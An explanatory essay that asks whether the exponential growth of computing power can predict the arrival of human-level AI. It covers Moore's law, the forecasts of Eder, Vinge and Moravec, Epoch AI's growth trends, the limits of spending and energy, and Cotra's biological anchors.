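# Does the doubling of computing power tell us when human-level AI will arrive?

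## The argument from computing growth to a date for human-level AI

Computing power has grown roughly exponentially since engineers began building computers from electronic parts. The best-known description of this growth is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, an engineer who in 1965 described a steady doubling in the number of components on a chip. In its popular form, the law is that computing power doubles every eighteen months. Since the 1970s, a number of computer scientists, philosophers and novelists have used it to predict when human-level AI will arrive, meaning a system that matches people across most cognitive work. They estimate how much computing the human brain does, compare that with the computers of their time, and calculate how many years of doubling would close the gap.

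In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how to calculate when computers will have "sufficient raw power to match a human intellect" by estimating the brain's capacity and extrapolating processor speed along Moore's law. This is reasonable for raw power, but predicting when human-level AI will arrive takes further assumptions, which people who make the argument often leave unstated.

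### Three historical wordings

Stuart Armstrong studied AI predictions at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In a blog post, *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, he complained that the same argument kept appearing in his material. He summarized it as "Moore's Law hence AI!" and gave three examples.

Dani Eder gave the bluntest version of the argument in a 1994 newsgroup posting, which Armstrong and Sotala cite in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Eder estimated that the human brain had about a million times the raw power of computers at the time, added that "computer capacity doubles every two years or so", and concluded that in about forty years "the computers will be as powerful as human brains". Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about what Eder was claiming. One pointed out that he speaks only of sheer power, and another asked what power a brain has if not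 intelligence. "Powerful" can refer to either operations per second or the ability to think, and the argument is persuasive mostly when readers don't ask which meaning is intended.

The second example comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) based his belief that "the creation of greater than human intelligence will occur during the next thirty years" largely on the hardware trend. The full paper is more guarded than this quotation. It describes four possible routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close interfaces between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first three depend much on hardware. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

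Armstrong's third quotation, which he dates to 1977, is from the roboticist Hans Moravec, then at Stanford. A version of the essay does date from that year, Moravec's *Intelligent Machines* (1977), and the quoted words also appear in his *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), a revision of a text he had dated July 1976. The passage opens with "Suppose my projections are correct" and continues "Suppose further that software development keeps pace". Moravec predicts that "machines able to think as well as humans begin to appear in 10 years" only if both suppositions hold.

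### The quantities involved

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period. If computing power has a doubling time of eighteen months, 1 unit becomes 2 after eighteen months, 4 after three years and 8 after four and a half. This multiplies computing power by about 1.59 each year and about 100 in ten years. With a doubling time of twelve months, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years, which is what Bostrom expected from the most recent data he had. With a doubling time of two years, it grows only 32-fold.

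A millionfold increase takes very nearly twenty doublings (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). At two years each, they take forty years, which matches Eder's figure. At eighteen months each, they take thirty.

People usually plot such growth on a logarithmic scale, where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Each step on the scale is a factor of ten, called an order of magnitude, and equals about 3.3 doublings, or five years at the eighteen-month rate. Moravec's price data showed the cost of an electronic switch falling at this same rate, tenfold every five years, once he counted gains in speed and reliability.

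At that rate, Moravec's millionfold gap would have taken thirty years to close, but his early forecast was ten because it did not rest on the steady trend alone. He expected prices to drop a hundredfold in the first five years, as cheap processors went into stoves, televisions and cars, and he assumed that many machines could share the job. A million dollars would already buy a thousand small computers, and he reckoned that in ten years it would buy the equivalent of a million of them.

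Computing power can mean a rate or an amount, and mixing the two causes much confusion. Amounts are usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Rates are measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. A machine that runs at 1,000 FLOP/s performs 60,000 FLOP in a minute, while a machine that runs at 100 FLOP/s takes ten minutes. Vinge suggested that someone might likewise build a human equivalent on weaker hardware by accepting a mind that was literally slow, though he thought this far-fetched.

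Today's systems use computing for both training and inference. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers using a large body of data, and inference is the use of the finished model. Suppose, with invented figures, that training takes 10^24 FLOP and each answer takes 10^15. The training run then uses as much computing as a billion answers. Moravec and Eder compared a working brain with a working computer, so their threshold is a rate of computing for inference. It doesn't include the computing needed to find the right program first.

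Forecasts also have different targets. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, describes human-level AI as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, and adds that the term has several variants worth distinguishing. Many recent forecasts are instead about transformative AI, which would change the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A system with serious gaps in its abilities might do that if it were cheap and good at the right work, while a human-level system might change rather little if it cost more to run than a human salary. Vinge's "greater than human intelligence" is a third target, more demanding than Moravec's machines that think as well as people.

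### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. The trend continues: computing power goes on doubling at the stated rate until it reaches the threshold.
2. Some known amount of computing power suffices for human-level AI.
3. The software exists by the time the hardware does.
4. Someone devotes that much computing power to the task.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. The first two give the year in which sufficiently powerful machines become available. The third is that a program able to achieve human-level AI with that much power exists in that year, and the fourth is that somebody runs it. Such a machine running that program is human-level AI. The doubling rule is relevant only to premise 1, and even there we have only a record of past doublings and a reason, good or bad, to expect more.

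Premises 2 and 3, one about hardware and the other about software, are not really separate, because how much computing power is enough depends on the program. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made this point in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which responded to an early version of the essay. He saw no guarantee that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the existing processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers could reach it with good enough programs. These views are consistent, since no amount of computing power is enough for the wrong program, but the field may long ago have passed the amount that a very good one needs.

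Moravec's own estimates vary in the same way. He estimated that matching the human visual system would take 100,000 PDP-10s, the standard AI research computer of the time, if programmers hand-wrote the code in machine language. Interpreted Lisp, which is far easier to write, would require 10 to 100 times as many machines. If engineers rewired the components for the task, a single PDP-10's worth might be enough. These estimates for a single function of the brain differ by a factor of up to ten million, even without any disagreement about neurons. McCarthy suggested that the existing machines might be enough. Moravec later allowed that such a view can seem plausible for reasoning, but called it preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

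AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* lays out the argument of inventor Ray Kurzweil's book in numbered steps, including one in which all living human intelligence "operates at" around 10^26 computations per second. A reader who accepts intelligence as a number of computations has already granted premises 2 and 3, and it is easy to do so without noticing. But Kurzweil himself warns in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* that raw speed and memory are not enough by themselves.

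Premise 4 gets the least attention, perhaps because it sounds trivial, but it was not trivial in the 1970s. By Moravec's measure of processing, a typical computer at a major AI centre could manage at most 10 million bits per second. Time-sharing cut this to about a million for each user, a high-level language to 100,000, and an interpreter to perhaps 10,000. A researcher at one of the world's best-equipped laboratories thus had a thousandth of the machine's power. The largest scientific computers were about a hundred times faster than that machine, and they were mostly busy with physics and chemistry. Vinge argued that in the long run somebody will always pay, but his argument depends on competition rather than on the doubling of computing power. He held that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that if one country forbids it, another will develop it.

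### Three readings of "implies"

Whether the growth of computing power implies human-level AI by some date depends on what "implies" means.

The conclusion does not follow logically from premise 1, because the premise can be true and the conclusion false, for instance if nobody ever finds the software. Armstrong mocked the idea of a common scale by asking where Excel 2003 and StarCraft II would sit on a ranking of hardware. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, once publicly rejected the inference, arguing that no one understands how general learning works. The novelist William Hertling replied that nobody who knows about AI believes that Moore's law will produce it spontaneously.

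One reader of Armstrong's post argued that premise 3 is already true. He said theorists already have designs, such as AIXItl, that in effect search through every program up to a given length, and that such a design must work on a fast enough computer. Since computing power grows exponentially, he thought we only had to wait for that computer. Others answered that the search grows exponentially too, and that the whole visible universe might not hold enough computing power for it. The arithmetic supports them, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidates, so each doubling of computing power adds only one bit to the length that can be searched. Thirty years of Moore's law would add twenty bits to that length, which is less than three letters of ordinary text.

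The second reading is a conditional forecast: if the other premises hold, human-level AI arrives by the date. Moravec's passage has this form. Armstrong and Sotala accept "if A, then B" as a valid kind of prediction because it still rules some futures out. But they distinguish grind, where enough money and labour bring a fairly predictable result, from insight, where progress depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Moore's law may be the best example of grind. They hold that extending it to AI is valid only if the predictor has shown that AI needs no new insights, and predictors often skip that step. Moravec did support his condition by saying that big computers are great programming aids. That is a reason to expect software development to speed up, but it doesn't show that the software would be ready in the same decade.

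Hertling compares computer hardware to aircraft engines, arguing that the Wright brothers flew when they did because engines had become powerful enough for their weight. If he is right and human-level AI requires brain-like computing power, then the year machines reach that power is the earliest such AI could arrive, and it could arrive much later. Vinge accepted this. He expected the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had substantially passed the brain. Hertling, though, says we can learn a great deal about the timing from the year hardware matches the brain, but we can do so only if we also have a view on how long the software will take.

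The third reading, the weakest and most defensible, is that growth in computing power raises the probability of human-level AI by a given date without settling whether it will arrive by then. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the four premises have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four are true is about 24%. If chip-making had seemed to be nearing its limits and the first probability were 0.3, the result would be about 8%. In this example, the trend triples the probability but still leaves it below a quarter. These figures are minimums, because human-level AI could also arrive by a route on which one of the premises is false.

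The best short case for this reading comes from another reader of Armstrong's post, who asked what we would expect if hardware had stayed at its 1970s level. Quite possibly, the most efficient program for human-level AI that people could find would be too demanding to run, or even to experiment with. Two observations support this. Performance on many problems improves with hardware, and *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) makes the stronger claim that AI systems tend to improve at the same pace as researchers get faster machines. The brain, the only known example of human-level intelligence, also appears to do a great deal of computing.

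Faster hardware may also help to make premise 3 true. Moravec was writing a program to steer a vehicle by television camera, and it needed several minutes to process each image. He could often judge a change to the program only after tens of images, so a single test took hours. He could not reasonably try ideas that slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, though he would have tried them on faster machines. In *Reflections on 2025*, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie draws a similar lesson from his own work. He spent months at Oxford designing refined model structures by hand, and in early 2021 a simple system with far more training compute beat them. He traces the lesson back to Moravec's *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976).

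Both observations are weaker than they look. The problems on which hardware helps most may be unrepresentative. The reader who offered the stagnation argument also warned against specialists who see a machine outdo people in their own narrow field and assume that the remaining problems are about as hard. The brain is a single case, produced by evolution. McCarthy objected to Moravec that evolution could not have reached some possible designs, so a designed mind might need much less computing than an evolved one. If so, human-level AI would arrive sooner, and the brain would be a poor guide to the date.

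## What is doubling, how fast, and what could stop it

Premise 1 must specify what doubles and how fast. According to the popular rule, computing power doubles every eighteen months, but neither the quantity nor the rate comes from Moore.

### Where the eighteen months came from

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until the chip is so crowded that defects spoil too many chips. He estimated that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each was about 50 in 1965. This number had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975 after about ten doublings.

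In 1975 Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, revised the rate in a conference paper, *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*. He attributed the past growth to bigger chips, smaller components and layouts that wasted less space. He thought engineers had almost run out of wasted space to reclaim, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by about 1980.

People usually credit the eighteen-month figure to David House, an Intel executive. His figure was for computer performance, which should double sooner than transistor count because the transistors were also getting faster. Moore later said that he had given one year and then two, but never eighteen months. Doubling every two years means multiplying by 1.41 each year, and doubling every eighteen months means multiplying by 1.59, so faster transistors had to multiply performance by about 1.12 each year. Chip makers got such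 gains by raising clock speeds until the mid-2000s, when heat largely stopped further increases. Most of the improvement since then has come from running more operations in parallel. This suits AI, because training consists largely of multiplications that can be done at the same time.

All three versions are called Moore's law. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes it as computing power on chips doubling about every two years over five decades, which combines Moore's second rate with House's quantity. The choice of rate matters because, over fifty years, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by about 34 million, while doubling every eighteen months multiplies it by about ten billion.

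### Current growth rates

The computing that goes into AI has grown much faster than any version of Moore's law. Most current estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counts GPU clusters and AI data centres as supercomputers, studied more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. The installed total, meaning the combined computing speed of all the AI chips in the world, has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's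 data.

| Quantity | Growth per year (range) | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.41× | 24 months | Moore's 1975 rate |
| Speed of the chips used in leading training runs (FLOP/s) | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | 24 months | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance of AI chips (FLOP/s per dollar) | 1.35× (1.25–1.47) | 28 months | Epoch AI |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 (FLOP/s) | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
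| Largest single AI data centre, since August 2024 (FLOP/s) | 3.3× (2.3–5.1) | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| All installed AI computing, since 2022 (FLOP/s) | 3.3× (2.7–4.1) | 7 months | *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* |
| AI computing added each quarter, since 2024 (FLOP/s) | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 (FLOP) | 5× (4–6) | 5 months | Epoch AI |

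Individual chips improve at about Moore's 1975 rate, and computing per dollar improves a little more slowly. Any measure of computing that grows much faster includes the effect of buying more chips.

These rates are less certain than a doubling time quoted to the month suggests. Epoch AI fitted the data-centre trend to only ten sites, each the largest of its time, from a Google site with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip from 2022) to a Meta site with 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch produced the range in the table by varying its estimates for these sites within their margins of error, and calls the range illustrative. The growth is also uneven. Epoch expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, until the second half of 2027, when bigger sites should bring the record back to trend.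 The largest data centre may also not be the largest training cluster, since a company can divide a site among several jobs.

Growth in training compute is hard to measure because companies often don't publish the figures. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) warns that most figures for the largest recent runs are informal estimates, and cites an interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year for growth from 2022 to 2024. The bottom of that interval is slower than doubling every eighteen months. The longer series from 2020 gives a much narrower interval, but a change of pace within the last two or three years would be hard to detect.

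Growth in the installed total does seem to have slowed. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions of AI computing grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and only about 2.5 times a year since. The total is the sum of past additions minus retired hardware, so its growth rate follows the growth rate of additions with a delay. If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too. It may already be close to that rate, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times over the latest year. Epoch also sees some evidence that growth in additions has slowed further since 2024, but this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

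### What produces the growth in training compute

A training run's compute is the speed of each chip times the number of chips times the length of the run, reduced to allow for the time chips spend waiting. Epoch AI estimated that since 2018, chip speed has grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. The product of these rates is about 3.6-fold a year, while the same analysis directly estimates that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year. The two differ because Epoch lacks some figures for many models. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for the rest.

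That split doesn't show how much of the growth depends on money. Training compute can also be written as price-performance times hardware spending times training time. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grows by a factor of 1.35 a year and that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, which together make 1.89. Training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, so the remaining factor of about 2.6 must come mostly from hardware spending.

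An independent estimate is somewhat lower. Each year, the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubled and their performance grew by a factor of 2.5, according to Epoch AI. This estimate covers supercomputers rather than training runs, and a different period from the first. Developers may also be getting more out of the same chips. Across the 22 models for which Epoch had figures, hardware utilization improved by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

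Longer training also costs more, because a company that rents chips pays by the hour. The bill for its largest run therefore grows 3.7 times a year (5 divided by 1.35). The leading developers' total spending on computing is growing at a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's grows 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

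The eighteen-month rule predicts growth of 1.59 times a year. Even if hardware improved exactly that fast, growth of 5 times a year would still need a further factor of about 3.1 every year, mostly from more spending. Over five years, the rule gives a tenfold increase, while growth of 5 times a year gives about 3,100-fold. Bigger budgets and longer runs have to supply the remaining factor of 310. The rule also overstates hardware progress, since the measured rate of 1.35 times a year improves computing per dollar only 4.5-fold over five years.

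The eighteen-month rule described what engineers could make. A forecaster who replaces it with the faster trend in training compute is mostly predicting how much companies will spend.

### Why the spending has to slow

Longer training runs are likely to be the first source of compute growth to stop contributing. A developer who keeps training on the same chips misses the better chips and methods that arrive in the meantime, so eventually a run that started later would overtake. Epoch AI therefore estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that leading models will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but they would have to spend even more.

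Spending can outgrow the economy only by taking a larger share of it, and that share cannot go above 100%. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million. If that grew 3.7 times a year, it would reach about $25 billion after three years and $350 billion after five. In less than nine years, a single run would cost more than the annual output of the United States, which is roughly $30 trillion. Growth has to slow well before that, but we can't calculate when from these figures.

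Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. That share still has plenty of room to grow. The room for growth looks smaller in corporate investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, often called the hyperscalers, do most of the building. According to S&P Global (2026), these five companies made 13% of all capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts expect 52% by 2028. A 52% share cannot double, so the five companies' spending could double again only if total investment also rose.

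### Electricity, chips and capital

Bengio and colleagues conclude that inputs can technically keep growing at the current rate until around 2030. The largest models would then use roughly 3,000 times as much training compute as today's. Their report also gives a more cautious figure, a 125-fold increase by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. The first figure is about 25 times the second, a gap equal to two years of growth at 5 times a year.

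Electricity is a much-discussed limit. On current trends, the largest training runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, enough for millions of homes. Bengio and colleagues expect the power that the United States is building to support runs of about 10 gigawatts, so they think energy will probably not stop the growth this decade. However, 10 gigawatts is well below the top of that range. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site Amazon runs for Anthropic, one of the recent record holders for power at a single site, has about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Epoch AI also found that this record has doubled every ten months. At that pace, it would grow from 1.1 to 10 gigawatts in under three years. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, though this is still uncommon.

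Paying for a site that size may be harder than powering it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Ten gigawatts would then cost up to $500 billion, or about $320 billion at New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt.

Chip production is a tighter constraint in the short run. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the number of machines that print the chips is growing only 20% a year, yet available computing has been tripling each year. The rest of the increase has to come from better chip designs, more output per machine, and factories switching from other products to AI chips, which each factory can do only once.

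Scarcity also raises prices, so part of the extra spending buys no additional computing. The cost of a given amount of computing fell by around 30% a year over the past decade, by Wiblin's figures, but the rent for an H100 rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although much better chips were on sale by then. Price-performance can therefore worsen for a while, even though the decomposition treats it as improving steadily by 1.35 times a year.

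The largest training runs could grow faster than the supply of chips for some years, though, as long as their developers can buy a bigger share of it, because even the largest run uses very little of the world's supply. Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s sold through 2025, each with a maximum rate of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at low numerical precision. Running at that rate, all of them together could have done the whole of Grok 4's training in about three and a half hours. Real training is several times less efficient and usually can't spread over the whole world, but even a few days of the total would be a small fraction of a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI computing in 2025. But it also notes that AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and thinks a large acceleration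 in chip production would take dramatic changes in the economy.

The remaining constraint is capital, where the evidence of strain is most direct. Epoch AI found from company filings that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew about 70% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow grew about 23% a year. If those trends continue, capital expenditure will exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Choosing a different starting point for the trends shifts that date by about a quarter. The date also varies widely by company. Oracle had already crossed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. Amazon had $1.2 billion in cash left after investment in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operations brought in 30% more cash (The Next Web, 2026).

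All five companies can keep spending after they cross that line, because they are profitable and can borrow or sell shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* mentions that Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon has sold bonds. But while a company spending its own cash can act on its managers' beliefs about AI, one that needs outside money also has to persuade lenders and shareholders.

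The leading AI developers now plan projects costing far more than their own profits, and so far they have been able to raise the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes Anthropic as a test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The main reason for optimism is revenue. Wiblin estimates that the hyperscalers will invest about $600 billion in 2026, and that this investment would have to bring in about that much revenue every year to earn a good return. AI earned far less than that when he recorded this in July, but he expected OpenAI and Anthropic alone to reach an annual rate of over $200 billion by the end of the year. If the revenue does not come, Bengio and colleagues write, companies may cut investment sharply, and the 5-fold annual growth in training compute would slow substantially.

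The physical limits thus seem to allow several more years of fast growth, although perhaps not the full 3,000-fold increase. The financial limit is harder to estimate because it depends on how useful AI turns out to be. Premise 1 is therefore less independent than it looks, because growth in computing is supposed to bring about better AI, but investors will keep paying for that growth only if AI keeps getting better, or at least more profitable.

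### If spending levels off

Analysts expect spending to level off, but at a very high level. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. These forecasts deserve some suspicion because analysts badly underestimated 2026 spending less than a year ahead, and they may be doing the same for 2028. The consensus for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web.

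Suppose, however, that they are right. Level spending would still buy more computing each year because chips improve, but the amount would grow only as fast as price-performance. The table applies this to training compute. Its first row shows the current trend, and the other rows follow from the decomposition above.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
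| Current trend continues | 5× | 5 months | 17 months |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 6.5 months | 22 months |
| Runs stop getting longer, and spending grows 5% a year with the economy | 1.42× | 24 months | 6.6 years |
| Runs stop getting longer, and spending stays level | 1.35× | 28 months | 7.7 years |
| Eighteen-month rule, for comparison | 1.59× | 18 months | 5 years |

If spending is tied to the economy, the doubling time is two years, the same as Moore's 1975 rate. Doubling takes longer in both slow cases than under the eighteen-month rule. Better training methods would still let developers do more with the same compute, but that is progress in software rather than growth in computing power.

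Growth in the installed total would slow more gradually. Suppose yearly additions have been growing 2.5 times a year for a long time, then suddenly start growing only 1.35 times a year. Ignoring retired chips, the total would still grow about 1.8 times in the first year, because the latest additions are so large compared with everything before them. It would then grow 1.6 times in the second year and 1.5 in the third, and keep falling towards 1.35. For a few years, a developer could also keep its largest runs growing faster than its budget by giving them chips from other work, such as answering users or running smaller experiments.

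Once that reserve is gone, the two growth rates lead to very different timelines. A thousandfold increase in training compute takes a little over four years if compute grows 5 times a year, but 23 years if it grows 1.35 times a year.

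## From a brain-based threshold to a range of years

To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster also needs a compute threshold, the amount or rate of computing power that supposedly suffices for human-level AI. The rest is one line of arithmetic:

date = today + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ computing power available today)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. If today's machines have a thousandth of the threshold computing power, they need about ten more doublings, which take fifteen years at eighteen months each. If they have already passed the threshold, the logarithm is negative and the predicted date is in the past.

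### Estimating the brain's computing power

Forecasters have usually based the threshold on the human brain. A brain has no clock speed, so the estimates are indirect. Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its computations better than any other part of the brain's. In his 1998 paper, he estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would match the retina at a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gave him 10^14 instructions per second. His 1988 book *Mind Children* had put the figure at 10^13.

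This method measures the computing power a computer needs to produce the same output as the neurons, regardless of how they produce it. The multiplication by 100,000 is the weak step because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per gram as the retina, and that programmers could reproduce memory or language as efficiently as they had reproduced edge detection.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared several ways to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. One method counts the signals passing through synapses, the connections between neurons. According to figures that *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) takes from Carlsmith's report, the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal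 roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate each signal, the total is roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A second method, which Moravec had also used, scales up from artificial systems that do the work of a known part of the brain. A third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit, and a fourth starts from the communication traffic between neurons. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 is unlikely to be needed.

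By this standard, sufficient hardware already exists. At low precision, a single H100 runs at about twice Carlsmith's central figure, and fifty of them reach the top of the 10^13 to 10^17 range, yet human-level AI did not arrive with the chip's release. Either the brain does more computation than these estimates allow, or most of the difficulty lies in creating the right software, which the estimates assume we have.

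### How errors in the inputs move the date

A range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans four orders of magnitude, or 13.3 doublings. The number of years this covers depends on how fast computing power doubles.

| Doubling time | Shift in the date for each factor of ten in the threshold | Width of the window for four orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6.6 years | 27 years |
| 18 months | 5 years | 20 years |
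| 5 months | 17 months | 5.5 years |

An error in the threshold shifts the forecast by the same number of years however distant the date is, but an error in the doubling time adds up with each doubling. A forecaster who assumes that computing power doubles every eighteen months when it actually doubles every twenty-four will be off by five years after ten doublings and by fifteen years after thirty, which take 60 years rather than 45.

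An uncertain compute threshold translates into a narrow range of years only if fast growth lasts until compute reaches the top of the estimates. Suppose human-level AI needs a million times today's training compute. If compute grew fivefold each year, developers would get there in under nine years. If spending levelled off after the first thousandfold increase, and growth fell to the 1.35 times a year that better chips provide, the full increase would take about 27 years.

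The formula also treats the threshold as fixed, although better methods lower it. When they do, the gap closes from both sides:

years = doublings needed ÷ (doublings of computing power per year + halvings of the threshold per year)

Twenty doublings at eighteen months each take 30 years. If better software meanwhile halves the threshold every two and a half years, the wait falls to about 19 years, and if it halves the threshold every eight months, to about 9. A forecast with the correct hardware trend can therefore miss the date by ten years by misjudging software progress.

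### Running a mind and training one

Carlsmith's threshold, like Moravec's, leaves out the computation needed to make a mind. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first billion seconds, or 32 years, and it starts with whatever evolution has built into it. An H100 running at full speed would need about 16 years to perform the same amount of computation.

Artificial networks need far more training than that, because they learn less from each example. The computing needed for training also rises steeply with a network's size, because a larger network does more operations on each example and needs more examples to set its additional parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Cotra estimates that a model needing ten times as much computing to run needs about a hundred times as much to train.

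*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2021) defends Moravec for leaving training out of his estimate. When Moravec wrote, programmers typically built a chess program by hand and then ran it. Using millions of times as much computing to train a system as to run it became normal only after deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, took over the field. Moravec could not have known that AI would go in that direction, and the threshold he needed depended on it.

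### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, based her forecast of transformative AI on training compute. She illustrated "transformative" with world economic growth rising from about 3% to about 30% a year. She asked how many operations it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford that many.

Cotra first estimated the size of the model. She took the brain to run at 10^15 FLOP/s and assumed that a machine would need about ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the work a person does in one second. Typical networks do 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input, and at human speed they would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. A model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Her central figure was 3 × 10^14, slightly less than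 the number of synapses in a brain.

For the training itself she used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computing per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with the size of the model, and she took α to be about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI explains as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has improved the system. That may be about a second of experience for predicting the next word, or months for learning a complicated new skill. With H at 32 seconds and about 30 trillion examples, the formula gives 10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13, or roughly 10^31 FLOP.

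Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 shows that the horizon can be shorter than the task. Games last about 20 minutes, but the program learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, mostly by winning skirmishes rather than by planning. In a more general calculation, Cotra assumed that a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if the share is one fifth and 15 minutes if it is four fifths, which changes the computation needed for training by a factor of about 150,000. She had no experiment that could determine which share was right.

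She therefore used six estimates, the "biological anchors", and gave each a probability of being roughly correct.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing in one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon around 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
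| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon around 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon around one year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computing in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

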